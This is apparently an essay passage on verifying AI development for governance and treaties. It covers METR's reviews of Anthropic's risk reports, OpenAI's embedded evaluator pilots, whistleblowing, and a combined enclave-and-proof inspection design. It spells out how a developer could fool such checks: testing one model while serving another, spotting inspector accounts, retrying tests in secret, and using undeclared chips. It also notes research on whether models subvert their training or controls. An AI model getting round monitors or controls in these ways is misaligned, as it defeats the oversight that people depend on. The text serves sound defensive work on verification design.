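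An earlier METR review shows how much an evaluator's access can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

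However, the review was a weak test of Anthropic's honesty. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on the internal report and did not yet have the access announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. Their position was like that of a warhead inspector who has seen more of the host's data but has not authenticated the instrument that produced it.

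METR had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers. According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories announced in October. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

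That right to describe the redactions is a useful addition to an information barrier because it lets outsiders know roughly how much of the argument they are missing, though they still cannot check the evidence. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible.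 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

The public statement may have been correct, but a reader could easily have thought the figure was well below two. Warhead inspectors would have the same difficulty with a pit whose mass was close to the threshold. Here, unlike in a warhead inspection, people who had seen the numbers could tell the public that the figure was close to two.

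OpenAI's arrangements are more restricted. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and request more access, but OpenAI decides on those requests and must approve each person.

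Transluce controls its own report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the unpublished findings still reach people outside the company's management. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

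Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people studying for four months whether models try to subvert their own training or the controls on them. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

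These companies chose their evaluators, set the terms and can decline to renew them. An evaluator who broke a confidentiality agreement could also face legal action in an American court. Rival states would not have the same protection. A Chinese official who had read an American company's training code could go home and describe it, and no court could undo the disclosure.

The closest nuclear parallel is therefore the exercises at Burghfield between Britain and the United States, which could already share weapon secrets. Rival governments might accept resident inspectors who see only chips, records and the outside of sealed equipment, but probably not a METR-style team from the other side.

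People can also reveal violations without seeing any code. Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among the methods that need the least preparation. If 50 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one would do so. A state that chose loyal staff and threatened their families could greatly reduce that chance. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no forbidden research is taking place, so that a company hiding such research would need more people to lie.

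### A combined design and its gaps

Suppose an agreement allows a company to offer the public only models that have passed a test for dangerous abilities. An enclave runs the test and signs the result. The company then commits to the model it will offer. The inspector asks questions through ordinary customer accounts, and the company supplies a cryptographic proof for any reply the inspector selects.

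A company could give valid signatures and proofs while the public uses a model that nobody tested. If nobody has broken the enclave, its signature shows that a model passed the test, and each proof shows that the committed model produced a reply. Neither shows that the two models are the same. The company can therefore test a harmless model, A, and commit to a dangerous one, B. The enclave correctly signs that A passed, and the company correctly proves that its replies came from B.

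If the hash from the test and the commitment were computed from different forms of the model, one from a file and the other from the weights in the form the proof system uses, they would differ even for an honest company, so comparing them would not reliably expose the swap. The enclave could instead calculate the commitment from the same weights it tests, and sign the commitment and the test result in one statement.

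That closes the gap, but the inspector then has to trust the enclave's hardware, which the proofs alone don't require. A host with a stolen key could sign a false statement that B had passed, and every later proof about B would depend on that statement.

Requests for proofs create another gap. A proof takes about 72 times as much computing as the reply, so ordinary customers would rarely ask for one. After the first request, the company could guess that the account was the inspector's and send it only replies from the approved model. To prevent this, the company could add a hash of every reply to a public log, mixing secret random numbers into the hashes to keep customers' words private. A random draw would then decide which replies the company had to prove came from the approved model. Customers, including the inspector, could check that their own replies were in the log.

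Combining the parts can also reveal secrets that each part protects on its own. The enclave releases one word per test, and the proofs reveal nothing about the weights. But the dates of new commitments show when the company changes its model, and a list of failed tests shows how much trouble it had making those changes. A competitor could use both to follow the company's progress.

To protect its secrets, the company could release only passes and hide its failures, but this would weaken the test because the company could retry in secret. If a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, 20 attempts give it a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. The enclave would have to count the attempts and stop at an agreed number. If the company has thousands of chips, the chips would all need to share a counter that the company cannot reset, and the inspector would have to trust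 that counter too.

Even with these repairs, the company could run model B for its own research on chips it never declared. Resident evaluators might hear about the project from staff, and power meters or intelligence agencies might reveal the data centre. These methods are useful partly because they fail for different reasons than a chip or a proof does. For example, an engineer could still tell evaluators about the project even if someone had stolen an enclave key.

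Nobody has built this combination. Enclaves, proofs of single replies and embedded evaluators exist separately, but the jointly guarded facility and the treaty-grade AI reader do not exist. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around chip-based and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that because the tools are immature, a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. Better tools would let governments turn the data centres back on for permitted work.
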